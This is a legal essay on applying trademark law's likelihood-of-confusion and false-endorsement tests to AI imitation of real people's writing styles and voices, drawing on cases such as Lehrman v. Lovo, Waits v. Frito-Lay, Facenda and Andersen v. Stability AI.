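# Trademark confusion tests as a standard for AI imitation of real people

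## Imitating a real person, and what trademark law means by confusion

Language models can write new text in the manner of a particular author, and speech models can produce new speech in a voice close to a particular speaker's. Some of these imitations are harmless and some are fraudulent, and the people who build or regulate models need a way to tell them apart. One candidate is trademark law's test for likelihood of confusion. When one seller copies another's brand, judges ask whether an appreciable number of reasonable people would probably be misled about who made or approved the product. United States courts also apply this test to claims of false endorsement, which involve using a person's identity to suggest approval that the person never gave.

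### What a model can imitate, and how

A model can imitate the word choice, sentence rhythm, and recurring subjects and jokes in a person's writing. Some writers are harder to imitate than others. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), a researcher who had further trained models on single authors' books said that the model for Tony Tulathimutte still had difficulty imitating his style. Tulathimutte had written fewer books to train on, and the model's versions of his sharp shifts in tone tended to be generic.

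A model can also imitate a person's voice, including its pitch, accent and pacing, or the way they answer questions, including what they would advise, object to or find funny. The writing tool Grammarly sold something similar in its Expert Review feature, which gave feedback "inspired by" well-known writers and scholars, including Stephen King and Carl Sagan. According to BusinessGhana's *Grammarly pulls AI author impersonation tool*, the company withdrew the feature after writers objected that they had never consented, and the journalist Julia Angwin became lead plaintiff in a lawsuit.

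Each of these can happen in a person's style, as an unnamed lookalike or soundalike, or as the person.

| | In the person's style | As an unnamed lookalike or soundalike | As the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A column labelled as a pastiche | The same column, unlabelled, under a name nobody knows | The column under the writer's byline |
| Voice | A narrator with the speaker's pacing but plainly another voice | A near-identical voice that gives no name | A voice that introduces itself as the speaker |
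| Manner of answering | Advice "as she might approach it" | A chatbot with her opinions and catchphrases and an invented name | A chatbot that answers under her name |

The left-hand column is style imitation, meaning new text or speech with someone's recognisable habits and no claim to be that person. The right-hand column is impersonation, meaning output presented so that it passes as a real person's words or voice, or as something that person approved. Impersonation in writing is far older than language models. Gupta and Ishihara mention criminal cases in which perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators (*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, 2026). The middle column needs a test because whether an unnamed likeness passes as the person depends on how people interpret it.

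Developers can avoid the problem by refusing requests to imitate a named person. In July 2026 ChatGPT began to decline requests for a named writer's exact style. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) reports that when asked for a chapter in Stephen King's voice, it instead offered "the hallmarks of atmospheric, character-driven horror and small-town dread". Euronews' *Copyright win* (2026) describes the same change using Hemingway as an example. ChatGPT's stated reason was copyright, so the refusal applies whether or not any reader would be fooled. Under a confusion test, it would depend on whether readers were likely to be fooled.

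### A columnist and four outputs

A hypothetical living newspaper columnist has written about city politics twice a week for twenty years. She opens each column with the price of a household item, calls officials by their first names, and ends with a question she leaves unanswered. She also reads her columns on local radio, so many people in the city know her voice. A user asks a model to write a column about a new parking charge as she would write it.

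- (A) The user reads the pastiche, enjoys it and shows it to nobody.
- (B) The user publishes the same column on a local news site, with no label, under an invented name.
- (C) The user publishes it under her byline.
- (D) The user releases it as a recording, in a synthetic voice like hers. Nobody in the recording says who is speaking.

The words are identical in all four. Something close to (B) has already happened to a real writer, although in her case the text itself was copied, while the columnist's imitator copies only a style. Kendzior (2026) complained that an AI-generated "biography" of her was on sale under the byline of a person who does not exist, and that it was almost word for word her own book *The Last American Road Trip*.

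### What trademark law is for

In *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), the US Supreme Court explained the purpose of trademarks. The whiskey company had objected to "Bad Spaniels", a squeaking rubber dog toy in the shape of a bottle. Justice Kagan began with the definition in the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute. A trademark is a word, name, symbol or device that identifies a seller's goods, distinguishes them from other people's, and indicates their source. Buyers who liked one bottle can find another from the same maker, and the maker is rewarded for making a good product. Confusion about source harms both buyers and makers, so Kagan treated it as directly opposed to the law's "twin goals" of helping consumers choose and protecting producers' goodwill.

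A byline serves a similar purpose. The columnist's regular readers use it to decide what to read and how much to trust a claim about a parking charge, and she relies on it to keep the credit for twenty years of being right. Output (C) undermines the byline for both her readers and her.

Courts did not always treat public confusion as the central question. Beebe's casebook *Trademark Law* reprints a 1912 decision in which an appeals court refused to let the Borden milk company stop a newcomer from selling ice cream under the Borden name. The court reasoned that deceiving the public wronged the company only if it diverted the company's sales, and the company sold no ordinary ice cream. Beebe notes that the newcomer would clearly infringe today. Applied to model imitation, the 1912 rule would let the columnist complain of (C) only if the fake column competed with hers for readers, while under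 the modern rule it is enough that readers are likely to think the column is hers.

### Source, sponsorship and affiliation

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, in govinfo's *False designations of origin, false descriptions, and dilution forbidden*, covers confusion about "affiliation, connection, or association" as well as "origin, sponsorship, or approval". The columnist's readers could make any of these different mistakes.

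Source confusion is the belief that she wrote the column or spoke the words. Sponsorship confusion is the belief that she approved it. Listeners to (D) might know that software produced the recording and still think she had licensed her voice. Affiliation confusion is the belief that she has some looser connection to it, as when a reader of (B) assumes the unknown name is her protégé's. Beebe's example is a suit between Uber and a small Florida events company called Uber Promotions, where the question was roughly whether someone looking for a party bus could reasonably think the two firms were connected.

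A lookalike can cause the same confusion even if the person's name isn't used. In *Allen v. National Video, Inc*, Chief Judge Motley (1985) ruled for the film-maker Woody Allen on his Lanham Act claim against a video rental chain that had used his double in an advertisement. The same court restated the holding in *Allen v. Men's World Outlet, Inc* (1988), saying the advertisement made it likely that consumers would be unsure whether Allen had endorsed the chain or was otherwise involved with it. Motley left Allen's state-law claim undecided because the photograph was not of him, but the use of a double did not prevent him from winning the confusion claim.

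The amount of confusion found depends heavily on which mistake people are asked about. In an excerpt that Beebe reprints, the law professors Mark Lemley and Mark McKenna describe a humour magazine that ran a mock advertisement for a beer called "Michelob Oily". Only six percent of people surveyed thought Michelob was selling such a beer, but a majority thought the magazine needed the brewer's permission to run the ad, and the magazine lost the lawsuit. Lemley and McKenna would let courts presume that confusion about source, or about responsibility for quality, affects what people buy. They would require the plaintiff to prove that effect when the confusion is about a vaguer relationship.

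Courts have not settled whether a false belief about sponsorship or affiliation is enough on its own. In a case about unlicensed T-shirts in university colours, a federal appeals court held that buyers' belief in official sponsorship was enough, whether or not they cared about it. More recently, a Texas court rejected an affiliation theory in a dispute over maritime survival equipment. Tushnet (2025), in *court rejects affiliation confusion theory for lack of harm*, argues that the customers there had no reason to think about affiliation, and that plaintiffs who rely on anything beyond confusion about source should have to show harm.

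There is also a circularity here, which Beebe takes from the treatise writer J. Thomas McCarthy. If people think a use needs permission, the owner can stop unpermitted uses. People then see only permitted uses and conclude that permission is needed. Beliefs about AI imitation are new enough to be shaped this way. If most chatbots refuse to write like living authors, readers may come to assume that any imitation they meet has the author's permission, and measured confusion would rise even if imitators did nothing new. So a finding that readers of (C) think the columnist wrote it deserves more weight than a finding that readers of (B) suspect some arrangement with her.

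Trademark lawyers also speak of reverse confusion, in which a large newcomer floods the market and the public starts to credit the older, smaller firm's goods to the newcomer. For the columnist, this would mean readers thinking a model had written her own columns. None of the four outputs would show that on its own; it would take a great many of them.

### Why the audience's belief counts and the imitator's intention does not

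Section 43(a) imposes liability for a use that is "likely to cause confusion, or to cause mistake, or to deceive". This wording concerns the use's effect on other people, which follows from the law's purpose. A column falsely attributed to a columnist misinforms readers who trust it and harms the columnist's reputation equally, whether the publisher acted deliberately or by mistake.

Intent still plays a minor role. Courts weigh it among other factors, and they sometimes treat deliberate copying as evidence that the copy confuses people. But intent can be missing, as in the Uber case. The judge found it hard to believe that the national company had set out to crush a local one ("Elephants don't look out for gerbils when they plow through the bush") and gave intent little weight. Conversely, the court in the Borden case was willing to assume fraud and still found no claim.

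Much of the test's appeal for language models is that it depends on what readers believe about a column, which can be measured by asking them. Intent is harder to establish, because it is disputed whether a model intends anything, and a developer seldom knows what a particular user has in mind.

### The user and the downstream audience

Asking readers requires deciding which readers to ask. In (A), the only reader is the person who requested the pastiche. In the other three, the column reaches a downstream audience of people who see it after the user has published it and who never saw the request.

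Trademark courts met the same split in physical goods and named the result post-sale confusion. In a 1955 case that Beebe describes, a company sold an electric clock for about $30 that copied the look of a luxury clock priced at $175 or more. Buyers could see the electric cord and knew what they were getting. But the court reasoned that their visitors would probably not notice the cord or the maker's name, and that this was enough to make the copying unlawful. In 1991 another appeals court applied the idea to fiberglass kits that copied Ferrari bodies. The maker, Roberts, had told customers plainly that the cars were not Ferraris, but he lost because the public would see them on the road. In Ferrari's survey, 68% of respondents could not tell a photograph of a similar replica from one of the genuine car, but both cars had their badges removed, so the court gave the figure limited weight.

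The post-sale confusion doctrine has critics. Judge Kennedy, dissenting in the Ferrari case, wrote that the majority never clearly defined who was supposed to be confused. Kennedy also thought the majority was using the confusion test to protect the design's exclusivity, and the majority did say that replicas would erode Ferrari's association with the design even if onlookers were not fooled. Part of the dispute goes back to 1962, when Congress deleted the word "purchasers" from the statute. Some courts read this as extending the law to confusion among the general public. Written Description's *recent critiques of post sale confusion* (2018) reports that Sheff reads the change as extending the law to potential purchasers, while McKenna objects to any focus on the plaintiff's customers instead of the defendant's. Raustiala and Sprigman, in *Rethinking Post-Sale Confusion*, conclude that post-sale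 confusion is real but rare. Zhao, in *Morals in Place of Markets*, asks what harm a passer-by's mistake does.

That last question is easier to answer for a column than for a car. Someone who sees a fake Ferrari in traffic doesn't buy anything or act on the mistake. The column in (C) is written for its reader, who may vote or complain to the council because of it. The reader is the one consuming the product in the ordinary sense, though they look like a bystander to the developer, whose customer is the user. The objections to post-sale confusion are therefore weaker here than in the cases that prompted them.

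Someone who has just typed a request to a model would hardly think the columnist wrote the answer. In a similar case in Beebe, a shopper searched Amazon for a watch brand and got a list of other brands, each clearly named, and the appeals court found no infringement. But knowing that a machine is answering prevents only confusion about source. A user of Grammarly's Expert Review could know that software wrote every word and still believe that Stephen King had agreed to take part. So the question about approval applies to users, while the questions about approval and authorship both apply to the downstream audience.

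Pooling users and readers in one survey would give a misleading result. If, hypothetically, no users but 40% of readers mistook (C) for the columnist's work, the result for a sample drawn half from each group would be 20%, which is wrong for both groups.

### The question in testable form

The proposal can be stated as an experiment. Researchers would show each output to its likely audience, in the form that audience would see or hear it, and ask who wrote or spoke it and whether anyone else approved it. They would then count how many people wrongly name the columnist, with an allowance for guessing. Could this measure distinguish (A) from (C), and where would (B) and (D) fall on it?

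The measure should easily separate (A) from (C) if each goes to its own audience. If a researcher showed strangers only the text, the two would score the same, because the text is identical. Any difference the measure detects comes from the byline, the place of publication and what the reader already knows, most of which a model has no access to while writing.

The Lanham Act also leaves a gap around (A), because it covers only uses in commerce and in connection with goods or services. A private joke meets neither condition, although the developer that sells access to the model is certainly in business. Anyone who borrows the test as a standard for models can keep the question about belief and drop the commercial requirement.

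(B) is harder to classify. Source confusion may be low because the byline is invented, unless the columnist's style is so distinctive that readers decide she is using a pen name. Most readers will wrongly think that a person by that name exists and wrote the piece. The confusion test does not cover that mistake, because it is not about the columnist. It also does not cover her most likely complaint, that someone has copied her style and profited from it.

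The result for (D) depends on how many listeners know the voice. Those who do may conclude that she is speaking without hearing her name, as the viewers of National Video's advertisement needed no caption. Listeners from another city would hear only an unfamiliar voice reading a column about parking. The same recording could therefore score high in one place and near zero in another.

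## When a voice, a name or a writing style identifies someone

Under section 43(a), a plaintiff must first show that the copied feature works as a mark of source. If it does, the court then considers whether the copy was likely to confuse anyone. A byline easily meets the first requirement. The columnist's voice in output (D) and her stylistic habits in output (B) are harder cases, because the audience also experiences them as part of the column.

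### Soundalikes in advertisements

Courts first faced this problem in cases about commercials. In *Booth v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1973), the actress Shirley Booth, who had played the maid Hazel on television, sued over a detergent commercial in which someone imitated her voice for a cartoon Hazel. She lost. Her trademark claim depended on whether her voice "functions as a trademark or trade name entitling it to protection".

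In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), an appeals court ruled for Bette Midler after an advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a Ford commercial she had turned down. People often cite the case as the leading one on soundalikes, but the court applied California's law on appropriating a person's identity rather than trademark law, so Midler did not have to prove that anyone was confused.

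A federal claim succeeded four years later in the same appeals court. *Who Owns an AI Celebrity?* (Cravens and Stott, 2026) describes a Doritos commercial whose makers deliberately chose a singer who could imitate Tom Waits. The court upheld Waits's state-law claim. It also upheld his federal false endorsement claim, because listeners could believe he had performed in the commercial or approved it.

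### Why the voice actors lost in *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Lovo sells subscription software that reads text aloud. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage alleged that Lovo's staff, using anonymous screen names, had hired them through the freelance site Fiverr. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400, and told them it would use the recordings only internally. It then sold clones of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out when they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman, and friends and colleagues who heard it told them the same.

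In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Oetken (2025) was ruling on Lovo's motion to dismiss, so he took these allegations as true and decided only whether they stated a legal claim. He rejected Lovo's argument that a voice alone could never qualify for protection under the Lanham Act. The statute's wording, "name, symbol, or device", is broad, and other courts had allowed claims over Bruce Lee's image on T-shirts and over altered recordings of a famous football broadcaster. He saw no reason to treat voices differently from pictures.

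Lovo also argued that the actors weren't celebrities. Oetken replied that section 43(a) requires likely confusion, not celebrity. A completely anonymous face could not support a claim, because nobody would infer that an unknown person was endorsing anything. But Lehrman and Sage had alleged that they were well known and sought after in their trade, and that was enough at this stage.

The narrators lost because their voices were mainly the product they sold, while a trademark's primary function is to identify a product's source. Oetken admitted that the celebrity endorsement cases fit this rule badly, since celebrities also sell their personas, and he suggested that those cases might be seen as an exception. He was reluctant to extend the exception to people paid to narrate scripts. Their clients were buying tone, timbre and delivery, and used the recordings as their own content. He held that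 voices used in this way would be protected only if they worked "primarily as source identifiers rather than as products themselves".

He compared the claim to one for trade dress, the branch of trademark law that covers a product's overall look. The Supreme Court has observed that even an unusual design, such as a cocktail shaker shaped like a penguin, is almost always meant to make the product more useful or appealing, not to identify its maker. A plaintiff who claims a product design as a mark therefore has to prove secondary meaning, which means that the public has come to associate the design with one source. Courts look for advertising spending, consumer studies, media coverage, and long and exclusive use. Lehrman and Sage had alleged almost none of this.

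Oetken relied on *Pirone v. MacMillan* (1990) to show that more fame would not have helped. In that case, Babe Ruth's daughters sued a publisher that had put three photographs of the baseball player in a commemorative calendar. They had registered his name as a trademark for paper goods, and everyone recognised him, but they lost because the photographs showed buyers what was in the calendar, not who had published or sponsored it. In an earlier case involving Elvis Presley's estate, the court similarly refused to treat the singer's general likeness as a mark. However, it thought that one picture of Presley in a jumpsuit, holding a microphone in a singing pose, probably was a mark because it had served as an identifying symbol in advertising and promotion.

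The same distinction applies to names in print. Readers recognize the columnist's name equally whether it appears in the headline of an article attacking her or in the byline, as in (C). The headline identifies her as the article's subject, while the byline identifies her as its source.

Because Oetken found no protectable mark, he did not consider confusion, and the number of podcast listeners who thought they were hearing Lehrman made no difference to the trademark claim. The actors' claims under New York's publicity statute, which doesn't require such a mark, went ahead. The actors later filed another version of their complaint, and Lovo, in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), asked the court to dismiss the claim about training.

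### A new actor who happens to sound the same

Oetken used a hypothetical to defend the requirement that a voice do more than indicate identity to count as a mark. In it, a new voice actor happens to sound very like Lehrman. If indicating identity were enough, Lehrman could sue, and the newcomer's innocence would be no defence. Small differences between the voices would not decide the case either, because similarity is only one of eight factors in that court's confusion test.

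Trademark owners can also transfer their rights. Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which later won claims that stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. A voice that counted as a mark could be transferred too. Oetken concluded that the actors' theory would let any performer sue a doppelgänger and would create "a cause of action for, in effect, plagiarism".

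The hypothetical is weaker when the audience sees the newcomer's name. Those listeners are much less likely to think they are hearing Lehrman, so the newcomer should usually win on confusion. The hypothetical is stronger for uncredited narration, where nothing corrects a listener who mistakes the voice for Lehrman's. In that case, a newcomer who happens to sound like Lehrman could fool as many people as the clone does.

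But Lovo made Kyle Snow from Lehrman's recordings, while the newcomer simply has that voice. Listeners can't hear this difference, so a test based only on what audiences believe cannot separate the two. One attraction of the test for language models was that nobody has to establish an imitator's intentions, but ignoring the imitator entirely also leaves out how the imitation was made. Some of that information can be recovered without asking about intent, because the developer has a record of which recordings went into a clone. Text is less clear-cut. A language model has learned from an enormous number of writers, and the nearest equivalent to Lehrman's recordings is often a request that names the columnist or a set of her columns pasted into the conversation.

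### Does the most exact clone get the least protection?

The ruling can look perverse, because a more accurate copy does the actor more harm without helping his trademark claim. An exact copy of Lehrman's voice can take work from him, as a tinny, half-recognisable one could not, because it is good enough to sell as narration. On Oetken's reasoning, that is also why the copied voice counts as a product rather than a mark that identifies its source.

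The accuracy of the clones played no part in the decision, though. Oetken looked at how the actors' own voices functioned in their market, which doesn't depend on how well Lovo copied them, so a claim over a poor clone would have failed too. An exact clone could still infringe if someone used it differently. If a bank ran a commercial in which the cloned voice recommended its mortgages and called itself Paul Lehrman, the case would be much closer to that of Woody Allen's double. Oetken distinguished the lookalike cases because the advertisers there were "pretending to be Woody Allen", whereas Lehrman's imaginary newcomer only works in the same trade.

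The podcast falls between these two and is the hardest case for the ruling. Someone who recognises the narrator will probably conclude that Lehrman took the job. That is a mistake about who performed a service, which is close to the ordinary meaning of source confusion, but the threshold test stops a court from considering it. The distinction between narrators and celebrities doesn't fully explain the result either. The football broadcaster John Facenda was also a narrator whose voice people valued for its sound. His estate's claim got further because the programme that used his voice promoted a video game, so viewers could think he was endorsing the game.

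Tushnet, in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, explains the endorsement cases more neatly. When a celebrity appears in an advertisement, the endorsement is itself a service, and the celebrity's identity is its mark. She sees the ruling as part of a trend since *Jack Daniel's* of courts confining trademark claims to features used as marks. She was glad that Oetken tied this to the purposes of trademark law, and she would like more courts to admit that it is "not an entirely empirical assessment".

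A survey can measure how many listeners connect a voice with Lehrman, but not whether his voice is the service he sells or the sign of who is providing it, because for a narrator it is both. Somebody has to decide which function counts, probably for whole categories of people at once, so a survey alone can't settle this kind of dispute.

The columnist has a better argument than Lehrman because she reads her own columns on the radio, and her listeners use her voice to tell that the views are hers. Lehrman reads other people's scripts, so listeners who recognise his voice learn nothing about whose opinions they are hearing. A defendant would answer that the columnist's voice is also part of the broadcast people tune in for. Under a test of primary function, a court could decide (D) for either side.

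### Can a prose style pass?

In (B) the byline is invented and there is no voice, so the columnist can rely only on her style. The closest legal category is trade dress, and she would have to begin by stating exactly what she claims. "Wry and plain-spoken" would be far too broad. She could do better by listing her habits, which are opening with a price, calling officials by their first names, and closing with a question she doesn't answer.

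She would then have to prove secondary meaning, and most writers would fail to do so. Her readers have always had a byline to tell them who wrote the column, so few have ever needed to recognise her from the prose. Some would be able to, but a court would want evidence that a substantial part of the relevant public does. She would also face an argument about functionality, since trade dress law does not protect features that competitors need to make a good product. Opening with the price of eggs, for example, is a sensible way for anyone to begin a column on the cost of living.

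Finally, she would face the problem that defeated Lehrman. Her readers come back for the way she writes, and if they are paying for that style, it looks like the product itself, just as the photographs of Ruth were the contents of the calendar.

The best current test of the question is a case about pictures, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which a group of artists sued several companies over image generators. Midjourney's chief executive had promoted a list of 4,700 artists whose styles the product could produce, and five of the plaintiffs brought Lanham Act claims against the company. They claimed false endorsement because Midjourney had used their names on that list and in a "showcase" of user-made images. They also claimed that Midjourney was profiting from imitations of their trade dress, by which they meant the recurring visual elements and techniques that made their work recognisable.

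The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied Midjourney's motion to dismiss both claims in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). Judge William Orrick thought that evidence was needed to decide whether a reasonably careful consumer would take the list and the showcase as endorsement. He was more cautious about style. He accepted that some of the artists' descriptions were vague and possibly too broad, and said that they had no rights over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". He also quoted McCarthy's treatise, which says that courts have "almost uniformly" refused trademark protection for an artist's style.

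Orrick let the style claim continue because he considered the descriptions of style together with the artists' other allegations. They had alleged that Midjourney advertised them by name and that CLIP, a component trained to match images with words, worked as a database of each artist's trade dress. A plaintiff in the columnist's position, facing an unlabelled pastiche under an invented name, would have no list or showcase to cite.

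The artists also rely on the model's output as evidence of public recognition, which is doubtful. If a generator responds to "Rutkowski" with something like a Rutkowski painting, that suggests its training data connected the name with the pictures. It doesn't follow that people who see the picture without the name will think of Rutkowski, and secondary meaning depends on whether they do.

Midjourney objected again that the artists had not identified the elements of their trade dress, but Orrick refused to revisit the point in the same court's *Order Denying Motion for Clarification or Reconsideration* (2024). Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros then denied the artists further training data in the court's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025). She wrote that both claims depended on whether people were likely to be confused about the artists' affiliation with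 Midjourney. Deciding the trade dress claim would mean comparing the artists' works with Midjourney's outputs, and she did not see how more training data would help.

In a *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists proposed a class-wide decision on whether Midjourney misappropriated trade dress "by generating images imitating their distinctive artistic styles". The defendants replied that individual issues would predominate. They have a point about style, because secondary meaning has to be shown for each artist. Evidence that the public recognises a Rutkowski dragon does not show that it recognises the work of the other artists on the list.

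The artists' style claim has survived one motion to dismiss, but no court has found that any of their styles is a mark, and none will decide the question soon. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), an order of 28 September 2026 moved the hearing on summary judgment and class certification to 29 September 2027. There is no trial date.

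### Registering a phrase or a clip

Two celebrities have tried to establish trademark rights in advance by registering small parts of their personas. *Celebrity Trademarks and AI Deepfakes* (Sterba and Hintz, 2026) reports that the actor Matthew McConaughey obtained eight federal registrations through his company. They include his delivery of the film line "alright, alright, alright" and two clips, each a few seconds long, of him on a porch and beside a Christmas tree. The registrations cover downloadable media and entertainment services. They give him a legal presumption that the marks are valid, so an opponent would have to argue first that the porch clip isn't a mark.

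Taylor Swift's company applied in April 2026 to register recordings of the phrases "Hey, it's Taylor" and "Hey, it's Taylor Swift". Neither had been registered when Cravens and Stott wrote in September. The phrases suit the gate better than the Christmas tree does, because a speaker says "Hey, it's Taylor" to tell listeners who is talking. A fake podcast that opened with the phrase in a copy of her voice would be using it for the same purpose.

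The same reasoning applies to the Presley pose, where a narrow, repeated sign can be a mark although the whole person is not. The columnist could use this reasoning too, if she ended every column with the same sentence and her paper printed it on its posters. But the protection is also narrow. Cravens and Stott point out that Swift's registrations would not automatically reach every generated song or interview that merely sounds like her. A listener may think of Taylor Swift on hearing a synthetic voice without taking the voice as a sign of who is behind the service.

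Hintz sees the same limit for McConaughey. If someone generates a McConaughey delivering a monologue on YouTube, the generated actor is the product, and *Lehrman* would be a precedent against McConaughey's claim. A company that used the clone to advertise its own goods would be in a much weaker position, though Hintz notes that state publicity law would probably cover that without any registration. He also thinks that training a model on the registered clips or supplying the tool is unlikely to infringe under present law. McConaughey's lawyer has conceded that nobody knows how a court will rule. The registrations give McConaughey's team a claim to test in court and let it send stronger warning letters in the meantime.

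A developer can easily turn a registered clip into a filter, since software can check whether an output reproduces one phrase in one voice. But that filter would miss nearly everything people mean by imitating Matthew McConaughey.

### People whom few would recognise

Most people have nothing they could register as a trademark. Lehrman's friends and colleagues recognized his voice on the podcast, but most other listeners presumably did not. Oetken accepted that recognition short of celebrity can be enough, but consumers must still be the ones who recognize the person, and someone who sells nothing to the public has no consumers.

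A hypothetical school secretary sends parents a weekly email. She always starts with the weather, never uses capitals and signs off with the lunch menu. Someone gives a model forty of these emails and asks for another that tells parents to pay for the school trip into a new bank account. A survey of the general public would find that almost nobody connects the style with a particular person, but nearly all the parents, who are the ones being asked to pay, might recognize it as hers.

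Lehrman lost on the distinction between a sign of who is speaking and the product itself, and on that point the secretary has the stronger case. Nobody reads her emails for the prose, and to the parents her habits are simply a sign of who is writing. She would still fail the gate, because her circle is small and her emails aren't a trade. A famous narrator has the opposite difficulty, because many people recognise his voice but it is also what he sells.

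Anyone adapting the test for models could ask whether the likely recipients of the output would recognise the person being imitated, rather than whether the general public would. The model often has no information about who the recipients are, and it can't look up whether they know a private person's style. But the request itself can identify the person, as when a user pastes in forty emails and asks for another from the same sender, even if only a few dozen people would recognise the result.

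## The factors courts weigh in false endorsement cases

Once a plaintiff has shown that a name, face or voice identifies her, the court must decide whether the defendant's use of it was likely to confuse people. Judges weigh several factors, eight in the version of the test used for claims about people. Tom Waits's suit over a corn chip commercial illustrates them well, because the evidence shows both how the advertisers made the imitation and how listeners understood it.

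### Tom Waits and the corn chips

In 1988 the advertising agency Tracy-Locke was preparing a radio commercial for Frito-Lay's new SalsaRio Doritos. According to *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, the agency modelled the script on "Step Right Up", a Tom Waits song that strings together sales pitches to mock them. Waits had turned down endorsements for ten years and told interviewers why.

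Executives rejected the first singer, who had a deep, bluesy voice. The agency then auditioned Stephen Carter, a musician who had performed Waits's songs for ten years and perfected an imitation of him. The creative team "did a double take". The musical director told Carter that he probably wouldn't get the part because sounding so much like Waits could cause legal trouble, but Carter got it.

At the recording session the executive producer, David Brenner, tried to get Carter to tone down his imitation of Waits, but neither the client nor the creative team liked the result. Brenner knew Waits would object, because Waits had once immediately refused to do a Diet Coke commercial for him. As a precaution, Brenner recorded another version with a different singer. On the day of release, an agency executive spoke by phone for ten minutes with a lawyer, who saw a real risk of a lawsuit but thought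 it would lack merit because the law does not protect a singer's style. The executive offered Frito-Lay both tapes, explained the risk and recommended Carter's. Frito-Lay chose it, and more than 250 stations broadcast it.

Waits heard the commercial while he was a guest on a Los Angeles radio programme. In testimony reproduced in the Tom Waits Library's *Copyright*, he said he spent days phoning friends to tell them the singer wasn't him, while other people rang to say they had heard his new Doritos ad. Quimbee's case summary, *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, reports that several witnesses testified they had believed Waits was singing. Carter also testified for Waits. The accounts of mistaken listeners were strong proof that the imitation fooled some people, though witnesses who come forward can't show what share of the audience made the same mistake.

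In 1990 a jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages for misappropriation of his voice under California law. More than half of the compensatory damages were for injury to his feelings. The jury also awarded $100,000 for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, and the judge awarded legal fees under the same statute. The Ninth Circuit upheld both findings of liability and removed only the $100,000, because it duplicated the California award. The finding of confusion therefore added nothing to Waits's damages, although it supported the award of fees.

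Frito-Lay and its advertising agency argued that Waits could not sue under the Lanham Act because a singer who refuses to do commercials does not compete with a maker of corn chips. According to *The Implications of Waits v. Frito-Lay for Advertisers Who Use Celebrity Sound-Alikes* (Buckley, 1994), the court still required competition for false advertising claims, but required a false endorsement plaintiff to have only an economic interest like a trademark owner's. On the California claim, the defendants argued that Waits had to be at least as famous as Bette Midler. The court replied that "well known" is a relative term and that the extent of a person's fame affects the size of the award. A columnist known in only one city would need both rulings to bring the same claims.

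### What each factor means for a person

The eight factors come from a later Ninth Circuit case, *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001). Each adapts a question that courts ask when they compare two brands.

1. *How well the intended audience knows the person.* This replaces the strength of a brand. Waits was never a superstar, but a court would look at how many of the people hearing the commercial knew his voice.
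2. *How closely the person's fame relates to the product.* With brands, a court asks whether the two products are alike. Many people sell no comparable product, so the court looks at what made them famous. A football commentator's apparent approval is more believable for a football game than for a mortgage.
3. *How similar the likeness is to the real person.* Carter's audition is about as strong as this evidence gets.
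4. *Whether anyone was actually confused.* The proof can be testimony, as in Waits's case, or a survey.
5. *Which marketing channels the two sides use.* Confusion is likelier if the person's own work reaches the public through the same shops, stations or websites as the defendant's product.
6. *How much care buyers take.* Someone choosing a bag of chips is unlikely to stop and ask whether the singer really agreed to advertise it.
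7. *Why the defendant chose this person.* An advertiser may want listeners to think of Waits without wanting them to believe he has agreed to anything, and the two can be hard to tell apart.
8. *Whether either side is likely to expand its product lines.* If singers often put their names on snacks, a listener has more reason to believe that this one has.

The eighth factor, whether the plaintiff is likely to expand into the defendant's market, is on the list partly by chance. Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, traces it to a 1961 suit in which the camera company Polaroid offered evidence that it might make such a move. The judge included the point in his list of factors, and other courts copied it. A different appeals court left buyers' care off its list, apparently because that was the issue in dispute in the case where the list first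 appeared. So a developer who borrows the factors shouldn't assume that anyone designed them as a set.

### Fitting the list to a dead broadcaster's voice

John Facenda narrated football films for NFL Films, the National Football League's production company, in a baritone that many fans called "the Voice of God". He died in 1984. In 2005 NFL Films made a 22-minute programme about the forthcoming video game *Madden NFL 06*, from which the league earned royalties. The programme used 13 seconds of Facenda's old recordings, filtered to sound computerised. His estate sued, arguing that viewers would think the estate had endorsed the game. Viewers who knew Facenda was dead could hardly think he had recommended the game himself, so they could only be mistaken about whether his heirs had approved.

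In the Third Circuit's *Facenda v. N.F.L. Films, Inc* (2008), Judge Ambro first had to choose a test, because his court had never ruled on a false endorsement claim. Its usual ten factors compare two sellers' marks, and one of them is whether the public might expect the first seller to make the second seller's product. Ambro found this "an uncomfortable fit" because Facenda's estate had no product to protect and wanted to control who could use his voice to promote anything.

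The court kept the substance of the ten factors but changed the wording to match *Downing*. For example, the strength of the mark became the person's recognition, and the relationship between the goods became the link between the person's fame and the product. One of the ten, how long the defendant had used the mark without any sign of confusion, had no counterpart in *Downing*, so the court added it to the factor on actual confusion. That helps a defendant who has sold something for years without a complaint, but it would have done little for the NFL, whose network showed the programme eight times in three days.

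The NFL argued that because the estate claimed an implied endorsement, it had to prove that real viewers had taken the programme as one. The NFL said such proof would be unnecessary for an express fake, such as recordings spliced so that Facenda told people to buy the game. Ambro answered that this distinction belongs to false advertising law, and that a false endorsement claim requires only that confusion be likely. This ruling was important to the estate because it had no survey and no evidence that any viewer had been confused. It had one expert, whose job was pricing celebrity appearances and who thought viewers would "probably" assume a connection.

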